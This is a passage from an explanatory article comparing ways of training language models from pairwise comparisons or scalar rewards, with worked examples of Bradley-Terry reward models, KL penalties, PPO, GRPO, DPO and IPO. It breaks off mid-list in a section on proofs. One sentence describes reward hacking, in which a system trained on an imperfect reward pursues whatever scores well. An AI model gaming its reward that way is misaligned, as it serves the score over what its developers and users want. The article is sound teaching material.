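# Training text generators from pairwise preferences or from scalar rewards

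## Comparisons, ratings and rewards in training text generators

A text generator is a computer program that responds to a prompt with text, such as a translation, a summary of news articles or an answer to a question. The best known are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model first learns to imitate a very large body of existing text, which makes it fluent but not reliably useful. Developers then train it further on judgements of its output. A person, or a program standing in for one, judges what the model wrote, and training makes the kinds of output that were judged better more probable.

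There are two main ways to train a text generator from judgements of its output. One turns the judgements into a numerical reward and applies reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that adjust a system's behaviour to raise its expected reward. The other changes the generator directly from judgements such as "this text is better than that one". Both grew out of work on robots, games and simulated agents. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the work from early experiments in which people gave numerical rewards to two 2011 papers that independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours. Researchers applied the approach to translation and summarisation some years later. OpenAI brought it to large language models at scale with its 2022 InstructGPT models, whose training method carried over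 to ChatGPT.

### A generator as a policy

For each prompt x, a text generator assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible complete output y. This distribution is called its policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Every training method discussed here works by changing these probabilities.

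In a game, each move changes the situation and may earn its own reward. Text training usually simplifies this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes treating the whole output as one action that receives one reward. This suits a judge who reads the finished text, but it makes it hard for the learner to assign credit to parts of the text, because a low score for a long summary doesn't show which sentence earned it.

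### Why the reward is missing

A chess program can learn from wins and losses, and a program that writes code can learn from whether the code passes its tests. Most writing has no such check. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows side by side two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two commercial models from the same prompt. One keeps to neat rhyming couplets and the other is looser, but neither is correct or incorrect. Lambert explains that nobody can write down a precise function for what people want from a model's output, which is why comparisons and ratings are used instead.

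Formulas can score text for some tasks. BLEU, long a standard measure in machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. But it needs a reference, and it can give low scores to good translations that are worded differently. Training on a formula can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system trained hard on an imperfect reward tends towards whatever scores well, including behaviour its designers never wanted.

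Developers also have people write good examples for the generator to imitate. This requires people who can produce the desired text, though, and many people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

### What a judge can give

A rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale. A comparison is a judgment that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better. A ranking puts several outputs in order and can be split into comparisons, so a ranking of four outputs gives six pairs. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same German-to-English translations. For ratings, people saw the German sentence with one translation and rated it from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). For comparisons, they saw the sentence with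 two translations and picked one or marked that they had no preference.

A rating records how good a rater thinks a text is, whereas a comparison records only which of two texts the rater prefers. If five texts are all rated 2, they are all poor. Comparing two of them would not show this. But rating requires a person to apply the same standard across hundreds of texts, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. In a comparison, the rater judges the two texts against each other. The section "Studies of how reliably people compare and rate texts" covers the evidence on how consistently people do each task.

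Some feedback falls between a comparison and a rating. Anthropic's early data collection for its Claude models used an eight-point scale for pairs of responses, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no neutral option, so each judgment also recorded how much better the preferred response was. People can also give a thumbs up or down, written criticism or corrections, but these matter less here.

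### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison contains no number, so anyone who wants to extract a reward from a pile of comparisons needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score s, and that the chance of one output beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

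P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Take three summaries of one article, A, B and C, with hidden scores 3, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in score | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 0.881 |
| A against C | 3 | 0.953 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.731 |

A judge who fits the model will still pick C over B about 27 times in 100, and how often this happens determines the size of the gap between B and C. If B won every time, the data would show that B is better but would put no upper bound on how much better, so the best-fitting difference would grow without limit.

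The model uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 103, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the scores cannot show whether all three summaries are good or all three are bad. The model also uses some comparisons to predict others. The odds are about 7.4 to 1 for A over B and about 2.7 to 1 for B over C, so the model multiplies them to predict odds of about 20 to 1 for A over C before anyone has compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed if real preferences combine this way, but they may not. No set of scores can fit a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert argues that real preferences can be circular like this when the choice is complex, and that they also drift over time and depend on how the question is framed.

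In practice the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the formula above. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P(winner beats loser), which is 0.313 if the network scores the winner one point above the loser and 1.313 if it scores the winner one point below. After training, the network can score outputs that no judge has seen.

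### Three choices that often run together

Choosing between preferences and rewards involves three decisions: what to ask the judge, what to fit to the answers, and what signal to use in each update of the policy. People often speak of these as a single decision. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinctions in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, which treats the format of feedback, the modelling of preferences and their use in training as separate topics. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise allows the training signal to be either a score or a preference label, and either can come directly from a source or from a model trained to supply it.

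Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings of translations and another on comparisons. For the first, they standardised each rater's scores to correct for harshness or generosity, averaged them across raters, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They then trained a network to predict this score by minimising squared error. They trained the second model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Both models gave each translation a single number, and the reinforcement learning that followed was the same. "Scalar reward" therefore describes what the policy receives, whether people gave ratings or comparisons. They also trained a policy directly on the logged ratings, without a reward model.

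| Judge gives | Learner fits first | Each policy update uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Reward model, by regression | Predicted score | Kreutzer and colleagues, first reward model |
| Comparisons | Reward model, by Bradley-Terry | Predicted score | Kreutzer and colleagues, second reward model |
| Ratings | Nothing | The rating itself | Kreutzer and colleagues, logged ratings |
| Comparisons | Nothing | Which of two outputs won | DPO |
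| Comparisons within a group of outputs | Nothing, or a model that compares | Share of comparisons won | Win-rate reward |

The second row, with rankings included, is ranking-based reward training. The fourth is direct preference training, whose best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO). Thinking Machines' *Preferences*, a page in an AI company's documentation, gives customers these two options for training on the same pairwise data. The last row combines comparisons with scalar rewards, since the judge only compares outputs but the policy receives a number, the win-rate reward. Developers also commonly convert ratings into pairs. For example, they match high-rated outputs with low-rated ones from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

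The field's terminology blurs the differences between these methods. Many writers use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, only for ranking-based reward training, while others apply it to every method in the table. The term also overlaps heavily with an older one, preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper usually cited as the start of RLHF used the older term for its approach.

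### The KL penalty

A reward model has seen a limited set of texts and can be badly wrong about texts unlike them. If training does nothing except raise the score, the policy can drift to exactly those places. The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting policy, in most cases a model already fine-tuned on good examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, draw outputs y from the current policy π and average ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The result is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on outputs that π_ref considered unlikely.

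Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, with rewards 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a probability of one half. Its average reward is 2. Moving to 90 per cent on the better output raises the average to 2.8, and the divergence from the starting policy is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Subtracting β times the divergence leaves 2.8 − 0.37 = 2.43 when β is 1, so the move improves on the starting 2, but it leaves only 2.8 − 1.10 = 1.70 when β is 3. The same reward therefore produces different policies at different values of β, and if an experiment compares two training methods without tuning β for each, its results may partly reflect the tuning. DPO has no separate penalty term to compute, but its formula contains the same β, for reasons derived in "How each kind of training works, step by step".

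### Three measures of interaction

Claims that one method "needs less feedback" are hard to assess without knowing which resource was limited. The most obvious one is the query budget, the number of judgements the learner may request. This is often the binding limit because people cost money and get tired.

The number of rounds also matters. If a thousand comparisons are collected in ten batches instead of all at once, later questions can depend on earlier answers. Once A has clearly beaten B and B has clearly beaten C, comparing A with C adds little information under the Bradley-Terry model, and a learner with another round can use it for a different comparison. Later rounds can also cover outputs that the policy did not produce at the start. But running several rounds can cost money. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, in which the labels arrive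 in several batches and the buyer throws out much of the first ones while the instructions are being settled.

A reward model can also score outputs sampled from the policy without further human judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues collected judgements on only 800 translations, in one round. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the policy produced five translations of each source sentence and the reward model scored all of them, as often as the computing budget allowed. *APRIL* (2018), a system for interactive summarisation, also separates the two stages. It first asks the user to compare summaries, then runs reinforcement learning without the user. Its successor, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), justifies the split by arguing that choosing good questions and searching for a good summary are different problems with different tools.

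Offline training uses a fixed dataset of outputs, often written by another model, while online training uses outputs freshly sampled from the current policy. Online training doesn't require new human judgements. The translation system just described, for example, was trained on fresh samples, but its set of human judgements stayed fixed. DPO can also be run online if some judge is available to compare the new outputs. When an online method beats an offline one, the gain may therefore come from the fresh outputs, from fresh judgements of them, or from both.

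### Simulated users and model judges

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from simulated judgements. The experimenter defines a true score for every output and a rule by which an artificial user answers questions about the outputs. Alongside their human study, Kreutzer and colleagues simulated ratings by computing BLEU against reference translations, and comparisons by putting the BLEU scores of two translations into the Bradley-Terry formula. *APRIL* tried several response rules for its artificial users. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generated six kinds of simulated feedback and fitted a reward model to each, across ten reinforcement-learning environments.

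Simulating human feedback costs less than collecting it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it avoids the delay between question and answer, the work of designing an interface, and the variability of human replies. A simulation also provides a known right answer against which to check the trained policy, which no human study can offer.

The drawback of simulating users is that the rule generating their responses can determine the result in advance. A simulated user who follows the Bradley-Terry formula gives an advantage to any method that assumes it. The scale of the scores also matters. If BLEU runs from 0 to 1, a perfect translation scores only 1 point more than a worthless one and wins just 73.1 per cent of the simulated comparisons, so the simulated user is a far noisier judge than any attentive reader would be.

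Another substitute for human raters is a model judge, a language model that reads the outputs and rates or compares them following written instructions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first to collect harmlessness comparisons this way, by prompting a model with principles that people had written. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers use model judges because hiring people is too expensive for most of them, and because collecting new human labels for each version of a policy takes too long. Unlike a formula, a model judge responds to meaning and style, but its judgments may differ systematically from those of the people it replaces, and there is no true score to check them against. The term "human-style" feedback covers both formulas and model judges, and findings from either apply to human feedback only to the extent that the substitute makes the same kinds of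 errors as people.

### The question and the evidence

Five kinds of evidence help show when a text generator learns better from comparisons directly and when it learns better from a scalar reward, given feedback of a certain quality and a limit on each of the three kinds of interaction. Mathematical proofs establish how many judgements a method needs, under assumptions such as the Bradley-Terry model that may not hold. Simulations test methods where the true scores are known, and studies of human judges measure how far real answers depart from the assumed ones. Experiments on language models compare the methods at realistic scale, usually with a model as the final judge. Developers' reports describe what companies chose for their own systems, but seldom what they tried and dropped.

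## How each kind of training works, step by step

The three summaries A, B and C, with true scores of 3, 1 and 0, are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose the policy starts out producing each a third of the time, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the winning chances already worked out for these scores. A real generator chooses among too many texts to list, but the formulas are the same.

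### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Ranking-based reward training begins with a set of comparisons. Write y_w for the output that won, y_l for the output that lost, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) as the logistic function, the loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer. Lambert describes how this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the output into a single number. Developers commonly train the reward model for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

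Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The size of the push is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is the probability the reward model had given to the opposite result. Suppose the model scores A two points above B, and A wins 881 of 1,000 comparisons. Each of A's wins widens the gap with a push of 0.119, and each of B's 119 wins narrows it with a push of 0.881. Both sets of pushes total about 105, so the gap stays at 2. If the model had put the gap at 1, the pushes from A's wins would have totaled about 237 and those from B's wins about 87, so the gap would have grown.

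Large gaps are hard to measure because the estimate depends on upsets. A gap of 9 points produces about one upset in 8,100 comparisons, so a developer with a few thousand comparisons of that pair could not tell a gap of 9 from a gap of 12.

People can also rank several outputs at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, whose method appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), showed labellers between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same output turned up in as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

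−(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This also saved computing, since the reward model had to process each of the nine outputs only once instead of once for every pair.

The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking without splitting it up. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of those left, and so on. For the order A, B, C the probability is

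e^3 / (e^3 + e^1 + e^0) × e^1 / (e^1 + e^0) = 0.844 × 0.731 = 0.617

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product, with the reward model's scores in the exponents. With only two outputs it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Neither loss accounts for how strongly the judge preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta did account for this by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that the reward model had to score a strongly preferred output further ahead. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink at larger scale.

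### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model is ready, the policy's task is to maximise the average, over outputs y that it samples itself, of the penalised reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence, so this is the objective from the previous section applied one output at a time. Text comes in discrete tokens, so nobody can calculate how a small change to an output would change its score. Policy-gradient methods get round this by changing the probability of outputs as they stand. The oldest, REINFORCE, samples an output and then updates the policy's parameters θ:

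θ ← θ + α × (R(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ ln π(y|x)

Here ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable, α is the step size, and b(x) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The difference R − b is the advantage. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy samples B. Without a baseline, the update makes B more probable because its score of 1 is positive, even though the policy's average output scores 1.33. With 1.33 as the baseline, the advantage is −0.33 and B becomes less probable. Over many samples the two versions agree, because A's larger reward outweighs B's, but the baseline removes much of the noise. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the reward model could just as well have assigned scores of 103, 101 and 100. Without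 a baseline, a single sample of C, the worst summary, would then produce a large update making C more probable. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting their reward model's scores so that answers written by people averaged 0.

As A becomes more common during training, its KL penalty rises and its penalised reward falls below 3. B and C become rarer than they were under the starting policy, so the logarithm in their penalty turns negative and their penalised rewards rise. The probabilities settle at 0.84 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.04 for C, where the penalised reward is 2.07 for all three and every advantage is zero.

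In leave-one-out REINFORCE, the baseline for each output is simply the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. If the first batch contains A, B and C once each, the baselines are 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and the advantages are 2.5, −0.5 and −2.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the InstructGPT team used, makes two additions to REINFORCE. It trains a value model, a further network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The baseline can then differ from token to token, which gives the learner some help in working out which part of a long summary earned the score. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises

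min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, an action with a positive advantage that has gone from a probability of 0.33 to 0.40 gets no further push from that batch. This lets developers take several gradient steps on the same samples, commonly one to four, without a destructively large change. For language models the ratio and the limit normally apply to each token separately.

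Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the limit but drops the value model. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, and so do rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The division preserves the relative spacing of rewards within a group but removes their overall scale, so a group of nearly equal outputs can drive an update as large as a group with one excellent output and two poor ones. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division for this reason. He adds that nearly uniform groups may be the valuable ones on hard problems, where a single sample finds the right answer. GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. The division therefore rescales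 the reward but not the penalty, and the resting point just calculated no longer holds exactly.

### One verdict, one step

Researchers in machine translation trained policies directly on individual judgements years before DPO. They called this structured prediction from partial information, or from bandit feedback. "Structured" means the output is a whole sentence or similar object, and "partial" means the learner gets a judgement on its output but never sees the correct answer. Their policies were log-linear models, in which p_w(y|x) is proportional to e^(w·φ(x, y)). The vector φ lists features of the input and output, such as which phrases the translation uses, and w gives each feature a weight.

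The scalar version came first. In each round of the algorithm that Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2015), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed, the system samples one translation, gets back a loss Δ between 0 and 1, and updates its weights:

w ← w − γ × Δ(y) × [φ(x, y) − average φ under the policy]

For a log-linear model, the term in brackets equals ∇ ln p_w(y|x), so the method is REINFORCE with a judge's score in place of a reward model and without a baseline or a KL penalty.

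Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, replaced the score with a comparison. Each round has four steps.

1. The system receives an input x.
2. It samples one output, y_i, from the policy and another, y_j, from the same policy with the sign of every weight reversed.
3. The judge compares them. Δ is 1 if y_i is worse than y_j and 0 otherwise.
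4. The system updates its weights by w ← w − γ × Δ × [φ(x, y_i) − φ(x, y_j) − the average of that difference].

Reversing the weights makes the policy's most likely outputs the least likely, so as training proceeds, the judge mostly compares a text that is likely under the policy with one that is unlikely. If the judge prefers the likely text, Δ is 0, so the policy changes only when the judge prefers the unlikely one.

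In the three-summary example, each summary has its own weight, and all the weights start at zero. Suppose the system draws C as y_i and A as y_j, and the judge prefers A. With a step size of 0.5, A's weight rises to 0.5 and C's falls to −0.5, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The next pair is more likely to have A as y_i and C as y_j, in which case the judge will probably prefer A again and the weights will not change.

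A yes-or-no verdict moves the weights by the same amount whether A is slightly better than C or far better. No penalty keeps the policy near its starting point either, so with enough rounds it would concentrate on A even if A were only slightly better. Sokolov and colleagues handled this by choosing when to stop based on performance on held-out text. They also tried setting Δ to the size of the difference between the two outputs' losses, so that larger differences count for more, but this requires a judge who can say how much better one text is than the other.

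The method needs many judgements. In the translation experiment, which used BLEU to simulate the judge, the pairwise system took about 115,000 rounds to reach its best performance, and each round required a new judgement. Each judgement also covers two texts, and Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy had objected earlier that this takes twice as much effort as scoring one.

### Deriving DPO

DPO also trains the policy without a separate reward model, but it starts from the KL-penalised objective and keeps the comparisons in a fixed dataset. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from a known formula for the policy that maximises that objective. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the formula is

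π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible output. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Substitute this for r(y) in the penalised reward. The terms in π_ref cancel, and the objective for any policy π becomes

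β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

For the three summaries, Z is e^3/3 + e^1/3 + e^0/3, or 7.93. Dividing each term by Z gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the same values the policy-gradient updates converged to. At these probabilities, all three summaries have the same penalised reward, 2.07, which equals β ln Z.

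The formula is little use for training as it stands, because Z is a sum over every text the generator could write. DPO avoids it by working backwards. The rearranged equation expresses the reward of any output in terms of the optimal policy, apart from the unknown β ln Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β ln Z appears in both and cancels:

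P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β ln[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and choose its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

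This is the reward-model loss from the start of the section, with the score replaced by β ln[π/π_ref], which Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. At the optimum in the example, the implicit reward is 0.93 for A, −1.07 for B and −2.07 for C. These are the true scores minus 2.07, so the gaps of 2 and 1 are unchanged, and exact DPO reaches the same policy as exact reinforcement learning on the true scores. Z also cancels for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, but it would remain for a rating of a single output because there would be no second reward to subtract.

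Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every output a nonzero probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from that function only by a constant for each prompt.

One training step on a comparison moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w) × [∇ ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π(y_l|x)]

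The bracketed term raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The factor in front of it measures how wrong the policy's current ordering is. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. Once A's implicit reward is 2 above B's, the factor is 0.119 for another A win and 0.881 for a B win. The policy therefore settles where the updates from A's wins and B's wins balance, as the reward model did. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, giving every pair equal weight, the language model could degenerate.

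### What IPO changes

The balance depends on B sometimes beating A, which may never happen in a dataset. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, and the best-fitting policy gives B zero probability. Raising β does not help, because an infinite gap in reward outweighs any finite penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens easily in small samples. If judges prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and the dataset has three comparisons, A will win all three just over half the time.

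A reward model fitted to the same data has the same problem in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem does less harm in practice, because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the trained model close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives each comparison a finite target. Let h be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds between winner and loser:

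h = ln[π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − ln[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss is −ln σ(βh), which falls for as long as h rises. The IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

which rises again once h passes 1/(2β). For two outputs, a uniform starting policy and a judge who always prefers the first, DPO goes to a probability of 1 for that output whatever the value of β. IPO goes to σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 when β is 1 and approaches one half as β grows. Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small policies on one verdict each for A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO always ended up producing only A, while IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when β was larger. These were toy problems with three or four possible outputs, and they show how the losses behave without settling which gives better language models.

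IPO also has a different objective. Azar and colleagues start with a general objective, which is to maximise the average of some increasing function of the win probability q, minus the KL penalty. If that function is the log-odds, ln[q / (1 − q)], the result is the objective that reinforcement learning and DPO share under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO uses the probability itself, so it maximises how often the policy's outputs beat those of the policy that supplied the comparison data, minus the same penalty. It therefore optimises a win-rate reward without reinforcement learning.

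### How much of the spacing survives

In the example, an output's win-rate reward is its average chance of beating a summary drawn from the uniform starting policy, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5. The reward is (0.5 + 0.881 + 0.953) / 3 ≈ 0.78 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.27 for C. Another option is to reward outputs by rank, with 2 for the best, 1 for the next and 0 for the last. Using each set of rewards in the formula for π*, with β still at 1, gives the following policies.

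| Signal | Reward for A, B, C | Probability of A, B, C | Probability of A if its true score were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | above 0.999 |
| Exact DPO (implicit reward) | 0.93, −1.07, −2.07 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | above 0.999 |
| Rank | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against the uniform policy | 0.78, 0.45, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 | 0.45 |

Ranks preserve only the order of the scores. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but ranking makes the two gaps equal, and raising A's score from 3 to 10 doesn't change its reward.

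Win rates preserve some of the spacing. The gap between A and B is 0.33 and the gap between B and C is 0.18, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 where the true ratio is 2 to 1. But a win rate cannot exceed 1, so once A wins nearly every comparison, further improvement adds almost nothing to its reward. This is why a score of 10 barely changes the last row. Win rates also depend on the opponents. When these are drawn from the trained policy (0.84, 0.11 and 0.04), most are copies of A, and the gap between A and B widens to 0.37 while the gap between B and C shrinks to 0.10. The same text can therefore receive a different reward later in training.

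The win-rate reward gives A a probability of only 0.43 mostly because of its scale. The true scores span 3 points and the win rates span about half a point, so the same β restrains the policy much more. Lowering β to 0.164 for the win-rate reward gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04, almost the same policy as the true scores. A similar adjustment only partly corrects the policy from the ranks. With β at 0.5 they give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so C has less than half the probability it should have, and no value of β can make equal gaps unequal. An experiment that compares these signals at a single β therefore largely measures the scale of the rewards. GRPO also removes most of the scale difference when it divides by the standard deviation. It turns the three win rates into advantages of 1.33, −0.24 and −1.09, very close to those it computes from the true scores.

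DPO matches the true scores in the table only if the preference rates it learns from are exact. This requires enough comparisons of each pair for upsets, in which the lower-scored answer wins, to appear at their true rate, or a network that can infer that rate from similar pairs. For a score of 10, that means observing an upset that happens about once in 8,100 comparisons. A reward model fitted to comparisons needs the same evidence. A rater can record a large gap with a single rating, if the scale is wide enough and the rater uses it consistently.

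Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum even when the judge's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward-model loss has a finite minimum. They assumed that the reward model and the policy can represent any function needed and that both stages of training reach their exact optimum.

### What each method stores, samples and reuses

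Even where two methods have the same optimum, they need different things to reach it.

| Method | Networks in use while the policy trains | Outputs the policy learns from | Use of each human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | Fresh samples from the policy | Fits the reward model, which can then score any number of outputs |
| Reward model with GRPO or leave-one-out REINFORCE | Policy, reference, reward model | Fresh samples, several for each prompt | Fits the reward model, as with PPO |
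| Pairwise structured prediction | Policy | A fresh pair each round | Drives one gradient step |
| DPO or IPO | Policy, reference | Stored pairs | Stays in the dataset for further passes or another policy |

A reward model lets developers use a small number of human judgements to score many outputs. The InstructGPT team had labellers rank outputs for about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. But any mistake in the reward model also carries over to every output it scores. After training, developers can also use the reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers.

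DPO generates no text during training, which avoids one of the most compute-intensive parts of reinforcement learning, and the reference policy's probabilities for the stored outputs need computing only once. It can also use comparisons that somebody else collected. Rafailov and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unknown model. Because DPO compares the model being trained with the reference policy, they first fine-tuned their own model on the winning responses so that the reference would resemble the source of the data. The implicit reward in a DPO-trained model could in principle label new pairs for further training, though Rafailov and colleagues left open how well that would work.

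Fresh sampling matters most for outputs that nobody has compared. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B. The DPO loss is then minimised when A is 7.4 times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for A, B and C meet this condition, but so do 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50, which produce C, the worst summary, half the time. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, in which the data covers two of three outputs and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. In a neural network, the probability of C will depend on side effects of the updates to A and B. Under reinforcement learning, the policy will sometimes sample C, and the reward model will score it. That score is an extrapolation, since the reward model wasn't trained on comparisons involving C either, but if it is roughly right, the next update makes C less probable.

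## Proofs about how much feedback each method needs

If every output has a hidden score, and a known formula such as Bradley-Terry links scores to verdicts, one can prove how many judgements a method needs before its policy comes within a given distance of the best one. Such a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. But the answers are rough, because an error "of order d/n" is some constant times d/n, and the proofs rarely give the constant. The formulas are therefore more useful for working out how an error changes with more data than for predicting its size.

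### What a one-bit answer costs

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. If a judge compares two equally good summaries 100 times, the measured win rate will be within about 0.05 of the true rate, 0.5, about two-thirds of the time. Getting that close 95% of the time takes nearly 400 comparisons.

A reward-based method must estimate the gap in score between two outputs from their win rate. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at win rate p is p(1 − p), so n comparisons measure the gap with a standard error of 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). Near an even split, a change of 0.05 in win rate corresponds to a change of 0.2 in the score gap. When one output nearly always wins, the curve is almost flat, so measuring the gap with the same precision takes far more comparisons.

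| True gap in score | Win rate of the better output | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 550 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 3,800 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 200,000 |

The number of ratings needed doesn't depend on the gap, but ratings are noisy too. If a rater's scores scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same precision takes 50 ratings of each output, or 100 in all. Two similar outputs need no more comparisons than that, though each comparison means reading two texts. For outputs 9 points apart, comparing takes 2,000 times as many judgments as rating.

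### Turning comparisons into rewards on demand

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) concluded in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that this loss of information mostly does not make learning from preferences fundamentally harder than learning from rewards. Their proof uses an interface between a judge who only compares outputs and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that expects a numerical reward. The interface stores every candidate reward function that still fits the judge's answers, and a fixed reference output, y₀. When the algorithm samples an output y and needs its reward, the interface takes these steps:

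1. It computes how far y scores above or below y₀ under each remaining candidate.
2. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns that difference as the reward, and the judge does nothing.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares y with y₀ many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a difference in score.
4. It returns that difference and drops the candidates that fit the answers so far badly.

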